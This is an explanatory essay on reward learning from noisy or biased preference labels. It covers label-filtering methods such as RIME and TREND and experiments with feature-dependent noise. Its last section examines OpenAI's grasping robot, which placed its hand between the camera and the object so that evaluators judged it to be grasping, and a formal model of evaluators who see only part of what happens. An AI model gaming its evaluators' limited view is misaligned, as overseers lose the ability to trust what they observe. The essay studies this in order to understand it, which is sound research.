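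A learner with few parameters faces the same problem, because it has to describe many segments with a few numbers. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of features. A plain fit finds the right relative weights if the label flips are unrelated to the features and the features are symmetrically distributed. Flips that depend on a feature can lead to the wrong relative weights even if they affect only a minority of labels.

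In their simulations, averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the plain fit missed the true direction by 0.38 radians (22 degrees) when labels were flipped at random, and by 0.59 radians (34 degrees) when flips were tied to an irrelevant feature and the features were skewed. Fits to the correct labels missed by about 9 degrees in both cases. Correcting for the overall flip rate made the sizes of the weights more accurate but barely changed either angle. None of the other methods they tried reduced the 34-degree error to less than 32 degrees.

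### What a fixed bias does

Suppose the teacher adds a fixed amount b to the true reward R of each segment, a different amount for different segments, and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[(R(A) + b(A)) − (R(B) + b(B))])).

As the number of labels grows, the frequencies of the answers approach the probabilities given by this formula, and the reward model fits those frequencies. At β = 1, the fitted reward therefore approaches R + b, plus a constant that is the same for all segments. R + b is the perceived return, which is the reward the teacher thinks the segment earns. Other values of β rescale the fitted reward without changing the order of the segments.

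Suppose segment A is worth 2, segment B is worth 1, and a teacher with β = 1 overrates B by 1.5. The teacher sees B as worth 2.5, which is 0.5 more than A, and so picks A in only 38% of comparisons. The table shows how often a majority vote picks A with an unbiased teacher, an unbiased teacher who flips 30% of answers, and the biased teacher, in that order.

| Labels | No bias | No bias, 30% flips | B overrated by 1.5 |
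|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 59% | 38% |
| 11 | 95% | 74% | 20% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 97% | under 1% |

A single label from the biased teacher is right more than a third of the time, but the majority of 101 labels is almost certain to be wrong. A fit to 101 labels gives a gap of −0.5, with a standard error of about 0.2. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.02, but the estimate stays near −0.5 when the true gap is +1.

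Reducing the teacher's random errors by raising β to 5 makes this worse. For an unbiased teacher, it would lift A's share from 73% to over 99%. With the bias, A's share falls from 38% to 8%, because the random errors had been keeping it closer to 50%.

### Which biases do no harm

A bias shared by both segments cancels, since the formula contains only the difference between b(A) and b(B). If the teacher overrates every segment by 1.5, all the comparisons stay the same. A bias towards one kind of behaviour also cancels if the system compares segments of that kind only with each other. But the labels then don't show how good that behaviour is relative to anything else, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

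A bias smaller than the true gap doesn't reverse the order either. If the teacher overrates B by only 0.5, A still wins 62% of comparisons. A majority vote then needs about 43 labels to be right 95% of the time, compared with 11 for an unbiased teacher. Such a bias only slows learning, as random noise does, but no number of labels can correct a bias that exceeds the gap.

This helps to explain an experiment from March 2026 that at first seems to contradict the argument. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained reward models on pairs of language-model replies that people had compared on a seven-level scale, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). They then corrupted between 25% and 100% of the labels, either with what they call systematic shift noise or by replacing labels with random ones. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a test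 in which the reward model has to pick the better of two replies:

| Labels corrupted | Systematic shift | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

The "systematic" shift in this experiment is a random error in the sense used here, because a coin toss decides whether each corrupted label moves one level up or down. Random labels did a great deal of harm and the shift did little, but the shift can't reverse a preference. A label of +1 becomes 0 or +2, so at worst a slight preference turns into a tie.

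A random label, in contrast, has a three in seven chance of favouring the wrong reply. When half the labels are random, a clear preference keeps its direction about 71% of the time and reverses 21% of the time. When 75% of labels are random, the right direction is still more likely, by 57% to 32%. At 100% the two are equally likely, and accuracy falls almost to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Both columns therefore fit the condition that the correct answer must be more likely than the wrong one. The exact scores deserve less weight because the paper gives one score per setting without a margin of error, and shifting every label can hardly be better than shifting three quarters of them.

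Afsharrad and colleagues meant the shift to represent people who consistently overstate or understate how strong their preferences are. Their method would probably handle such people, because it learns from the data how large a reward gap each level stands for, and exaggeration doesn't change which reply is better. The experiment didn't include a teacher who always moved labels towards the longer reply, which would be a bias of the kind in the worked example.

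### Can the learner find the wrong labels?

If the learner could identify wrong labels, it could discard or reverse them, and several methods try to do this by looking for labels that contradict the current reward model. Luo and colleagues show that this is hard even for random flips. Suppose the learner already knows the true reward gap d and has to decide from one label whether the teacher flipped it, when both cases are equally likely beforehand. The best possible test is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 0.7% for a gap of 5. A flipped label is therefore hard to distinguish from an unflipped one when the gap is small.

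Their own method gives every comparison a weight between 0 and 1. A label that agrees with the fitted model keeps a weight of 1. The weight falls as the disagreement grows, and at 0 the method treats the label as reversed. They tested the method on a small language model with randomly flipped labels. They scored each version by how often a separate reward model preferred its replies to those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels. As the flip rate rose from 10% to 30%, plain DPO fell from 46% to 34%, while the weighted method stayed between 53% and 55%, even though it flagged only about 30% of the flipped labels and at least half of the labels it flagged had not been flipped.

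The method depends on the first fitted model being roughly correct, and a strong bias undermines that. In the worked example, the fitted model ranks B above A, so the 62% of labels that favour B look correct and the 38% that favour A look like mistakes. A filter that removes labels that conflict with the model would therefore discard the correct ones.

The learner can't detect this problem from the labels alone. A teacher whose bias makes A seem worth 2 and B worth 2.5 gives the same answers as an unbiased teacher for whom those are the true values. Luo and colleagues' method has an extreme version of this ambiguity, since reversing every label and every weight leaves the fit equally good. They resolve it by starting from a fit that treats the labels as correct. To separate the true reward from the bias, the learner needs other information, such as a direct measurement of the outcome or knowledge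 of how the teacher errs.

### When the bias is known

If the designer knows b, the system can add b to the reward model's output when it predicts the teacher's answers and leave it out when it trains the agent. The reward model then approaches R instead of R + b, so more labels help again.

A known bias can even make a teacher more informative. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied robots that infer what people want by watching them act. They simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, optimism and random choice, in small artificial environments with 64 possible reward functions. When the robot knew exactly how the person erred, seven of the eight kinds had some setting that let the robot infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person.

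In a driving simulation, a robot learned more about the preferences of short-sighted drivers than far-sighted ones. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges between two cars, however much they value speed, so the robot learns almost nothing from watching. A short-sighted driver goes off the road to overtake if they care a lot about speed but merges if they care less, so the robot can infer their preference from what they do. With four possible reward functions, a robot that has no information about the driver has an average loss of 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4). Watching the far-sighted driver reduced the loss only to 1.383, while watching the most short-sighted one reduced it to 0.690.

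Random error can be informative too, because its frequency depends on the difference in reward between the two options. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases a learner can identify the reward completely from noisy choices like Stoc's but learn nothing about it from perfectly rational ones.

These benefits depend on the robot knowing what kind of error people make. When it treated people with systematic biases as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than its guesses before it had watched anyone. In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. A robot that assumes random noise infers that the small reward is nearly as valuable as the larger one. Knowing the right kind of bias often helped a great deal, even if the robot was wrong about how strong the bias was.

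The learners in *B-Pref* are in the same position as this robot, and Lee and colleagues suggest that approximating the teacher's irrationality might make them more efficient. But Chan and colleagues' results come from demonstrations, so the numbers may not carry over to comparisons.

### How accurate must the model of the teacher be?

No model of a person will be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives two answers, again for people who demonstrate a task. It measures the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ.

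The first theorem shows that when actions vary continuously, the inferred reward can be badly wrong even if the assumed model is arbitrarily close to a person's real behaviour in every situation. The proof constructs a person who differs from the model only at the exact actions in the data. In the paper's example, the person picks a number between 0 and 1. If they have a particular unusual preference, they are a billion times more likely than the model assumes to pick from a tiny interval. The interval can be so narrow that this hardly changes their overall behaviour. But if the only recorded choice falls inside it, that choice is strong evidence of the unusual preference, and a learner using the standard model misses that evidence.

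Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and their second theorem excludes this case by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount c everywhere. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/c times the divergence between the model and the person. But they also found a simple navigation task that violates the assumption.

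For short-sighted people, the bound on the divergence depends on the gap between the discount factor that the model assumes and the one the person uses. This bound is very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.9, it allows a divergence of 360. Two coins that land heads 99% and 1% of the time have a divergence of only about 4.5. The theorem therefore shows that the error shrinks as the model improves, but doesn't guarantee that it is small for any realistic bias.

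The experiments are more encouraging. Ten people steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. When the learner assumed that the pilots were near-perfect, it inferred the wrong position for the pad. The error fell steadily as the researchers made the assumed model more like the way people actually flew.

In simpler grid worlds, the researchers simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated the role of chance, and calculated exactly what a learner would infer from unlimited demonstrations. The inferred reward was still wrong, and the error grew with the bias. Since the learner already had unlimited data, only a better model of the person could reduce the error.

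## Are errors that depend on the behaviour shown harder to learn from?

A learner that has no model of its teacher can still try to filter out wrong labels. Researchers in preference-based reinforcement learning have tested this filtering mostly on uniform noise. In January 2026, Li and colleagues tested it on errors that depend on what the segments show. These errors were often, but not always, harder to learn from than uniform ones, and the results suggest that the filtering causes part of the difficulty.

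### How RIME filters labels

RIME, the method of Cheng and colleagues, follows PEBBLE but checks every label before the reward model trains on it. The check measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the label and the reward model's prediction. When the label names a winner, this divergence equals the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the teacher's answer. The divergence is 0.11 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%.

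Two thresholds decide what happens to the label:

- Below the lower threshold, the reward model trains on the label as it stands.
- Between the two thresholds, the system leaves the label out.
- Above the upper threshold, the system swaps the label and trains on the swapped version.

RIME fixes its upper threshold at 3 log 10, or about 6.9, so it swaps a teacher's label only when the reward model gives that label a probability below 1 in 1,000.

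The lower threshold moves during training. Suppose the loss on correct labels never exceeds some value ρ. The reward model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), so a flipped label gets at most 1 − exp(−ρ), and its loss is at least

−log(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −log ρ + ρ/2.

If ρ is 0.1, correct labels get a probability of at least 90.5% and flipped labels get at most 9.5%, so the loss on every flipped label is at least 2.35. RIME estimates ρ from the labels that passed the last check. It also adds an allowance for the spread of the divergences and shrinks this allowance over time, so the filter is lenient at first and stricter later.

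This separation works only when the reward model already assigns fairly high probability to the correct labels. On a pair with a true gap of 0.1, even a perfect reward model has a loss of 0.64 on the correct label and 0.74 on the flipped one, which are too close for a useful threshold to separate them.

At the start of training, the reward model makes no confident predictions, so RIME first trains it to predict the bonus that the agent receives for reaching new states in PEBBLE's exploration phase. Without this warm start, early filtering mistakes would shape the reward model that does the later filtering.

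Under uniform noise, the method worked well. Cheng and colleagues tested both algorithms at five error rates of up to 30%, with ten runs each. Averaged over the error rates, the results were:

| Task | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 692 | 838 |
| HalfCheetah (return) | 605 | 602 |
| Quadruped (return) | 209 | 416 |
| Button Press (success) | 50% | 86% |
| Sweep Into (success) | 19% | 52% |
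| Hammer (success) | 26% | 42% |

On Button Press with 30% of labels flipped, the full RIME method succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 22% for plain PEBBLE. RIME's success rate fell to 65% without the warm start, 51% without swapping and 35% without the lower threshold. Even with filtering, RIME did better with more labels. On Walker, also with 30% flipped, it scored 493 with 500 labels and 741 with 1,000.

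*TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models side by side instead of setting thresholds. Each model selects the 60% of labels in a batch on which its own loss is lowest, and the next model in a ring trains on them. The ring makes a model less likely to reinforce its own mistakes, and it worked better than having each model select labels for itself. On Hammer with 40% of labels flipped, about 80% of the selected labels were correct, compared with 60% before selection.

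Selection still left many errors, so Huang and colleagues also gave the agent one to three expert demonstrations. On Button Press with 40% of labels flipped, PEBBLE failed completely, selection alone reached about 40% success, and selection with one demonstration reached about 90%.

### Why filters need errors to look surprising

Both methods assume that a high loss indicates a wrong label. Experiments on how neural networks learn support this assumption. A network first learns patterns that hold across many examples and only later memorises the exceptions, so for a time its predictions follow the patterns and wrong labels produce a high loss.

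Uniform flips fit this hypothesis because they follow no pattern. If 200 of 1,000 labels are flipped at random, about 80% of the labels on any kind of pair are still correct. The reward model therefore learns the right order and gives each flipped label a low probability.

If all 200 errors instead fall on one kind of pair, which the teacher gets wrong every time, the reward model may learn the wrong order for those pairs. If it does, the filter won't remove any of the errors.

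The reward model may also avoid learning these errors, because one reward function has to account for all 1,000 labels. If the other 800 imply that upright walking is good, the model may predict the correct labels for the 200 as well, and the wrong labels then conflict with its predictions as much as random errors would. How well this works depends on the task and on how the reward model generalises from one kind of pair to another.

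Errors on nearly equal segments also pass the filter, because the reward model has no strong prediction about such pairs, but these errors do little harm. Whether an error passes the filter and how much it harms the agent's behaviour are separate properties, and the final return alone can't distinguish them. Li and colleagues report mainly returns, and they call a type of noise harder to detect whenever a learner with a filter ends up with a lower return than under uniform noise. Huang and colleagues measure detection more directly by counting the correct labels after selection.

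### Eight ways to make the error depend on the pair

Li and colleagues replace the single flip rate ε with a noise function N(τ₁, τ₂), which gives the probability that the teacher flips the label when it compares segments τ₁ and τ₂. This works like the last step of SimTeacher, except that the flip rate can differ from pair to pair. Uniform noise is the case where N is constant. N must also be symmetric, so the chance of an error can't depend on which segment comes first.

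The motivation is that people find some pairs harder than others. They may mix up two runs that look alike, overlook a small object in the picture, or struggle to judge jerky movements. Li and colleagues simulate eight types of noise:

| Noise | Labels that the simulated teacher flips |
|---|---|
| Distance | pairs whose states and actions are most alike |
| VAE | pairs that are most alike after a neural network has compressed each segment |
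| Magnitude | pairs that differ in a chosen feature, such as the force at the joints |
| Uncertainty | pairs to which the reward model gives nearly equal sums |
| Adversarial | pairs on which the wrong answer best fits the reward model's prediction |
| Distance hybrid | pairs that rank high on a mix of distance and uncertainty |
| VAE hybrid | pairs that rank high on a mix of VAE distance and uncertainty |
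| Magnitude hybrid | pairs that rank high on a mix of magnitude and uncertainty |

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. For HalfCheetah, it reduces the 1,150 numbers that describe a segment to 128. Uncertainty noise appears as "margin noise" in some of the paper's tables.

One formula in the paper makes the flip probability for distance noise fall smoothly as the segments become less alike. The probability is 1 divided by the squared distance, up to a maximum of 1. For the experiments, however, Li and colleagues used a cut-off, which they set to produce the desired share of wrong labels. Uncertainty and adversarial noise use cut-offs too. At a rate of 10%, a teacher with uncertainty noise gives the wrong answer for every pair in the tenth where the reward model's predictions are least certain. Asking about one of these pairs again would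 produce the same wrong answer as long as the pair stayed below the cut-off.

Uncertainty noise, adversarial noise and the three hybrids also depend on the learner, because the teacher gets different pairs wrong as the reward model changes. Li and colleagues justify uncertainty noise by arguing that comparisons that are hard for the reward model are often hard for people too. They designed adversarial noise to pass RIME's filter, and they call it purely hypothetical because it requires access to the correct answers.

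### What happened to RIME

The main experiments run RIME on Walker, HalfCheetah and Quadruped, with 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels wrong and five runs for each setting. Walker and HalfCheetah use 1,000 labels, and Quadruped uses 4,000. The table shows the average final return, out of a possible 1,000, with 10% and 40% of the labels wrong.

| Noise | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 40% |
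|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 120 | 652 | 309 | 575 | 102 |
| Distance | 777 | 360 | 585 | 270 | 443 | 89 |
| VAE | 884 | 94 | 601 | 212 | 402 | 130 |
| Magnitude | 905 | 271 | 642 | 114 | 568 | 107 |
| Uncertainty | 918 | 113 | 550 | 2 | 460 | 120 |
| Adversarial | 898 | 217 | 565 | 26 | 508 | 79 |
| Distance hybrid | 762 | 170 | 562 | 0 | 326 | 91 |
| VAE hybrid | 829 | 84 | 569 | 251 | 523 | 120 |
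| Magnitude hybrid | 728 | 90 | 522 | 79 | 478 | 58 |

On HalfCheetah with 40% noise, the agent's return was 309 under uniform noise but almost zero under either uncertainty noise or distance-hybrid noise. On Walker at the same rate, distance noise did much less harm than uniform noise. The agent's return was 360 under distance noise and 120 under uniform noise.

Distance noise is probably mild because it affects pairs of segments with similar states and actions. Such segments usually earn similar rewards, so a wrong answer about them does little harm. Li and colleagues give this explanation but add that it may not hold when similarity is measured in the compressed code. Training a network to reconstruct segments does not ensure that the code preserves what determines their reward, so two segments can have similar codes but very different rewards.

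Across the three tasks, feature-dependent noise gave a lower return than uniform noise in 83% of comparisons at a noise rate of 10%, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. It gave a lower return in 30 of 32 comparisons on HalfCheetah and 24 of 32 on Quadruped, but only 11 of 32 on Walker.

Although adversarial noise is designed to be harmful, it did less harm than uniform noise on Walker at all four rates, possibly because it does the most harm only when the reward model's prediction is already wrong. The teacher then gives the same wrong answer, and the filter accepts the label because it matches the prediction. When the reward model is mostly right, the least surprising wrong answers are on close pairs, where they do little damage.

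The pattern is more consistent on the robot-arm tasks. Li and colleagues tested five of the eight types of feature-dependent noise on Button Press, Sweep Into and Hammer, and returns were lower than with uniform noise in 49 of 60 comparisons (47 in the paper's own summary). On Button Press with 40% noise, the return was 1,238 with uniform noise and 68 with uncertainty noise. Magnitude noise was the exception, with a return of 2,907.

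### How much the averages can show

Five runs are few for results that vary this much. On Quadruped at 10%, uniform noise gave a mean of 575 with a standard deviation of 270, and distance-hybrid noise gave 326 with a standard deviation of 179. The difference of 249 has a standard error of about 145, so it could easily be due to chance.

Across all 96 comparisons on the three walking and running tasks, the same calculation gives only 14 differences larger than twice their standard error. Chance would produce about eight such differences even if the type of noise made no difference. In nine of the 14, feature-dependent noise was worse than uniform noise, and seven of those nine are on HalfCheetah at 30% or 40%. In the other five, all on Walker, it was less harmful. The collapse on HalfCheetah is far too large to be due to chance, but most of the smaller gaps are weak evidence that the type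 of noise matters.

The percentages are also less solid than they look because the comparisons share baselines. At each noise rate on each task, all eight types are compared with the same average of five uniform runs. If those five runs happen to go well, all eight comparisons shift in the same direction. The 83% at a noise rate of 10% comes from 24 comparisons that share only three baselines, and the baseline for Quadruped is the one with the standard deviation of 270.

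Magnitude-hybrid noise had a further advantage in the comparison. Li and colleagues tried several weights for its two components and report the one they call optimum for each task and noise rate, while the other two hybrids used equal weights throughout. If they selected the weight that did the most damage, some of that damage is luck, because the lowest of several noisy averages tends to lie below its true value. The chosen weights follow no clear pattern. As the noise rate increases, the share given to magnitude rises from 0.5 to 0.9 on Walker but falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on HalfCheetah.

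Magnitude noise has a more basic problem, because its formula breaks the paper's own symmetry requirement. Let Δ be the average size of the chosen feature in the first segment minus its average size in the second. The flip probability is

N = σ(β · log(1 + |Δ|) · sign(Δ)),

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, β is a scaling constant and sign(Δ) is 1 or −1. With β = 1 and Δ = 1, the flip probability is 2/3. If the same two segments appear in the other order, Δ is −1 and the probability is 1/3. In general, the two orders add up to 1, so N is symmetric only when it equals one half.

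If the order of the segments is random, the average flip probability is therefore one half for every pair, however much the feature differs between the segments. Taken literally, the formula describes a kind of uniform noise, which the program limits by capping the number of flips in each batch. But the results on Button Press differ too much from those for uniform noise for this to explain them fully, and the cap may affect which pairs are selected in a way the formula doesn't include. Li and colleagues suggest that magnitude noise is mild because RIME can easily learn that labels on pairs with large forces are wrong. This explanation is hard to assess without knowing which labels the program flipped.

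### Is the noise harder, or does the filter fail?

Li and colleagues also ran three methods without a filter: PEBBLE; SURF, which adds pairs that the reward model has labelled; and RUNE, which rewards the agent for visiting states where the reward model is uncertain. According to the paper, RIME failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. The returns in its tables give lower figures of 81%, 50% and 28% (26, 16 and 9 out of 32).

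Both counts understate RIME's performance because they compare it with the best of three rivals. Against PEBBLE alone, RIME had the higher return in 62 of 96 settings, so its filter, though designed for uniform noise, still helped more often than not. PEBBLE did better in 19 of 32 settings on HalfCheetah, 11 of 32 on Walker and 4 of 32 on Quadruped.

On HalfCheetah with 40% uniform noise, RIME beat PEBBLE by 309 to 234, but it scored almost nothing with two other kinds of noise at the same rate. With distance-hybrid noise, RIME scored 0 and PEBBLE scored 280. With uncertainty noise, RIME scored 2 and PEBBLE scored 188. The bad labels slowed PEBBLE down, but they stopped the agent from learning only when RIME filtered them.

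The likely cause is that RIME uses the reward model to check the labels that are supposed to correct it. Errors on pairs where the reward model is unsure can teach it the wrong preferences. Correct labels then disagree with its predictions, and the filter drops or even swaps them. SURF also trains the reward model on labels made from its own predictions, and it was often the worst of the four methods. Li and colleagues suspect that this training amplifies the teacher's errors. They did not count how many correct labels RIME discarded, which would have directly tested the explanation for RIME.

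PEBBLE's results also help show whether feature-dependent errors are harder to learn from in themselves. Excluding adversarial noise, for which the paper gives no PEBBLE results, these errors lowered PEBBLE's return below its level under uniform noise in 48 of 84 comparisons (57%). The same types of noise did so for RIME in 58 of 84 (69%). Magnitude-hybrid noise accounts for 11 of PEBBLE's 48, and without it the count is 37 of 72, about what chance would give. So for a learner without a filter, most of these types of error were no worse on average than the same number of random errors.

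A pattern in the teacher's errors helps if the learner is told which kind of pair the teacher gets wrong, because it can then ignore the labels on those pairs. With uniform noise, there is no such group to leave out. In a further experiment on Walker with similarity noise, Li and colleagues told the learner which type of noise to expect and had it ignore labels on the most similar pairs. When it was also given the share of wrong labels, it did better than plain RIME at every noise rate. Without that figure, training on only the less similar half of the pairs still helped at noise rates of 30% and 40%.

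Some other recent methods also use information from outside the noisy labels. *CleanRM* (2026), which concerns reward models for language models, points out that annotators tend to agree when an instruction is clear, so a single error rate for all labels is unrealistic. It uses a small set of clean labels in training. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) keeps a lower and an upper threshold like RIME's, but has an oracle label the uncertain pairs instead of discarding them.

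*Similarity as Reward Alignment* represents all the preferred segments as a set and rewards the agent for resembling it, rather than fitting individual comparisons. A few bad segments added at random should have little effect on this representation, but the effect would be larger if the teacher kept adding the same kind of bad segment.

### Vision-language models as teachers

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can replace the human labeller without access to the true reward. Its errors come from what it fails to recognise in the images, so no designer has to choose them, and this makes it a useful check on invented noise functions.

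Li and colleagues used three sizes of the model Qwen 2.5 VL, with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. The model described two images and then decided which was closer to the goal. If it reported no difference, the system discarded the pair. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Soccer, a robot arm pushes a ball into a goal. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents on labels with uniform noise at the same error rate. Higher returns are better, which on CartPole means closer to zero.

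| Task and measure | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, wrong labels | 45.8% | 7.0% | 0.8% |
| CartPole, return with the model's labels | −201 | −158 | −46 |
| CartPole, return with uniform noise | −2,237 | −22 | −23 |
| Soccer, wrong labels | 46.3% | 35.6% | 29.6% |
| Soccer, return with the model's labels | 5 | 301 | 85 |
| Soccer, return with uniform noise | 67 | 362 | 3 |

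The smallest model got almost half of the CartPole comparisons wrong, yet the agent learned the task. Most of the model's errors were on pairs of images in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle, so the reward model could still learn that upright is better than fallen. The agent failed when trained with uniform noise at the same rate, which also corrupts the obvious comparisons. By the formula for random flips, it would need about 140 times as many labels as with a clean teacher.

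The 32-billion-parameter model shows the reverse. Only 7% of its labels were wrong, but its agent scored −158, compared with −22 under uniform noise. For the largest model, the difference was smaller but in the same direction. The few errors may have been on pairs that mattered. The results could also be due to chance, because Li and colleagues ran the larger models only once.

No agent solved Soccer, so the returns there show little about the effect of the noise. Again, many of the errors, but not all, were on similar images. In one comparison, the ball was already in the goal, but the model described it as out of view and preferred the other image. Here the model misread the image, and nothing guarantees that such a mistake does little harm.

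Huang and colleagues tested their method, TREND, which selects low-loss labels, on labels from Gemini-1.5-Flash. On a task where the robot opens a drawer, 36.4% of the labels were wrong. A learner that used the labels unfiltered succeeded about 20% of the time, or 40% with a demonstration, while TREND succeeded about 90% of the time. Selecting low-loss labels can therefore work even when the errors were not injected at random. On Hammer and Button Press, however, up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, and TREND also struggled.

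### Structured errors without a favourite

The structure in the eight types of simulated noise determines only which pairs the teacher gets wrong. On those pairs, the teacher always prefers the worse segment. For example, a teacher with distance noise prefers a slow gait to a slightly faster one because the two are alike, but it still prefers a fast gait to a slow one when the difference is plain, so it has no general preference for slow gaits.

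Suppose an agent can walk with five gaits that earn 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points. A teacher with distance noise mislabels only the four neighbouring pairs (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on) out of the ten possible pairs. The gaits worth 5 and 4 points then win three of their four comparisons each, the gait worth 3 wins two, and the two worst gaits win one each. If every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit orders the gaits by their number of wins, so the two best share first place. An agent that chooses either of them loses at most one point, even though 40% of the labels are wrong.

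Adversarial noise comes closest to consistently rewarding the wrong behaviour. If the reward model overrates a gait, the agent moves towards it, and the teacher's labels may reinforce the mistake instead of correcting it. But the teacher has no preference of its own for the agent to discover. The mistake starts in the reward model and can involve a different gait in every run.

If an exploitable teacher ranks the gait worth 1 point above all the others and judges every other pair correctly, it gets four of the ten pairs wrong, as many as the teacher with distance noise. The worst gait then wins all four of its comparisons and ranks first, so an agent trained on these labels would learn to walk that way.

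## How did a grasping robot come to fool its evaluators?

The teacher who ranks the worst gait first is invented, but human teachers have made a similar mistake. In a June 2017 blog post, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers say they addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

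OpenAI's published account consists of three sentences and a short animation. It does not report how many labels the evaluators gave, how many training runs produced the false grasp, or how well the robot grasped after the fix. The 900 comparisons mentioned in the same post were for the backflip task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, write that the evaluators "sometimes" believed the hand was holding a ball, but OpenAI does not report how often this happened.

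Christiano and colleagues also do not mention the case in their 2017 paper on the same method, in either the conference version or the longer version with appendices. None of their eight robotics tasks involves grasping. So we know this error happened, but not how common it was.

The longer version shows that the researchers had thought about what evaluators can't see. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large joint forces from the standard reward for the robotics tasks, because a person watching a video can't see those forces. They also told their contractors to prefer a visible upright pendulum to one that had left the screen. Neither solution fits the grasping task well, because the researchers could hardly stop rewarding the robot for holding the object, and a hand often hides part of the object even in a real grasp.

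### How approval can produce a false grasp

A camera records the direction of each point but not its distance. Suppose the object is 100 cm from the lens and 10 cm to the right of the centre line, while the hand is 80 cm from the lens and 8 cm to the right. Both appear at the same place in the picture because 10/100 = 8/80, so the hand covers the object as it might in a real grasp, although they are about 20 cm apart.

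OpenAI did not publish a record of the training, but the method suggests how it probably went:

1. The arm moves more or less at random, and in some clips the hand passes in front of the object.
2. An evaluator compares one of these clips with a clip in which the hand is plainly somewhere else, and prefers the one that looks like a grasp.
3. The reward model learns to give higher numbers to that position of the hand.
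4. The agent trains on those numbers, so the hand spends more time there. New clips show the same position, and the evaluators approve of it again.

The robot only had to repeat movements that the reward model scored highly. It did not need to intend to deceive anyone, or even to have any information about the camera or the evaluators. A real grasp requires the fingers to close around the object, which random movement seldom achieves, so the robot probably came across the false grasp first.

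The reward model may have had enough information to tell a real grasp from an apparent one. In the robotics tasks of the 2017 paper, its input is measurements of the robot's body and surroundings, not the video. If the grasping experiment used the same design, the input included the distance between hand and object, but the labels did not train the model to treat that distance as important.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the endless rallies in Pong by collecting comparisons throughout training, but this would not have helped with the grasping robot. The evaluators couldn't see what was wrong, so new comparisons would only have confirmed the mistake.

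### Why more evaluators would not have helped

The evaluators could have been careful and still been fooled. The task instructions in the 2017 paper told contractors to judge only what they saw happen in a clip. Someone who followed that rule would still prefer a clip in which the hand seems to hold the object.

The error is systematic because everyone who watches from that camera lacks the same information about depth. Evaluators must have preferred the false grasp often enough for the robot to learn it. If it fooled most of them, asking more evaluators would only have made the wrong answer more certain.

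Adding a second camera at the side would have helped more than adding evaluators, because a side view would have shown the gap between the hand and the object. The white lines helped evaluators judge that gap from a single view.

### Why B-Pref's teachers cannot make this mistake

Suppose the true reward depends only on the distance between the hand and the object. In one clip, the hand stays 20 cm in front of the object, on the camera's line of sight. In another, it stays 20 cm to the side. The two clips earn the same reward at every step, but a person watching the camera's view would usually prefer the first, because it looks like a grasp.

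SimTeacher, which computes its answers from the rewards alone, can't favour the first clip for looking like a grasp, whatever its settings.

The teachers would also differ from the human evaluators when comparing a false grasp with a real one. If the real grasp earned more at every step, Oracle, Stoc, Mistake and Myopic would be more likely to choose it than the false one. Skip might discard the pair and Equal might call a tie, but neither would prefer the false grasp. Myopic could prefer it only if the rewards came at different times in the two clips, and would then do so even if the gap were in plain view.

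A simulated teacher can make such mistakes if its designer limits what it sees. Lang and Forré describe a 2024 experiment in which a simulated overseer had no information about whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad. The agent learned to go to the ghost.

### An evaluator who sees only part of what happens

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of such evaluators. They distinguish between what happened, which they write as a sequence of states s, and what the evaluator saw, which is a sequence of observations O(s). After seeing o, the evaluator has a belief B(s′ | o), which is the probability they assign to each sequence s′ that might have produced it. If G(s′) is the true return of s′, then the perceived return of s is

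G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′),

where the sum runs over all the sequences that could have happened. In words, the evaluator averages the true returns of the possible explanations, weighted by how likely each one seems. They then compare two clips by the Bradley-Terry formula, using perceived returns in place of true ones.

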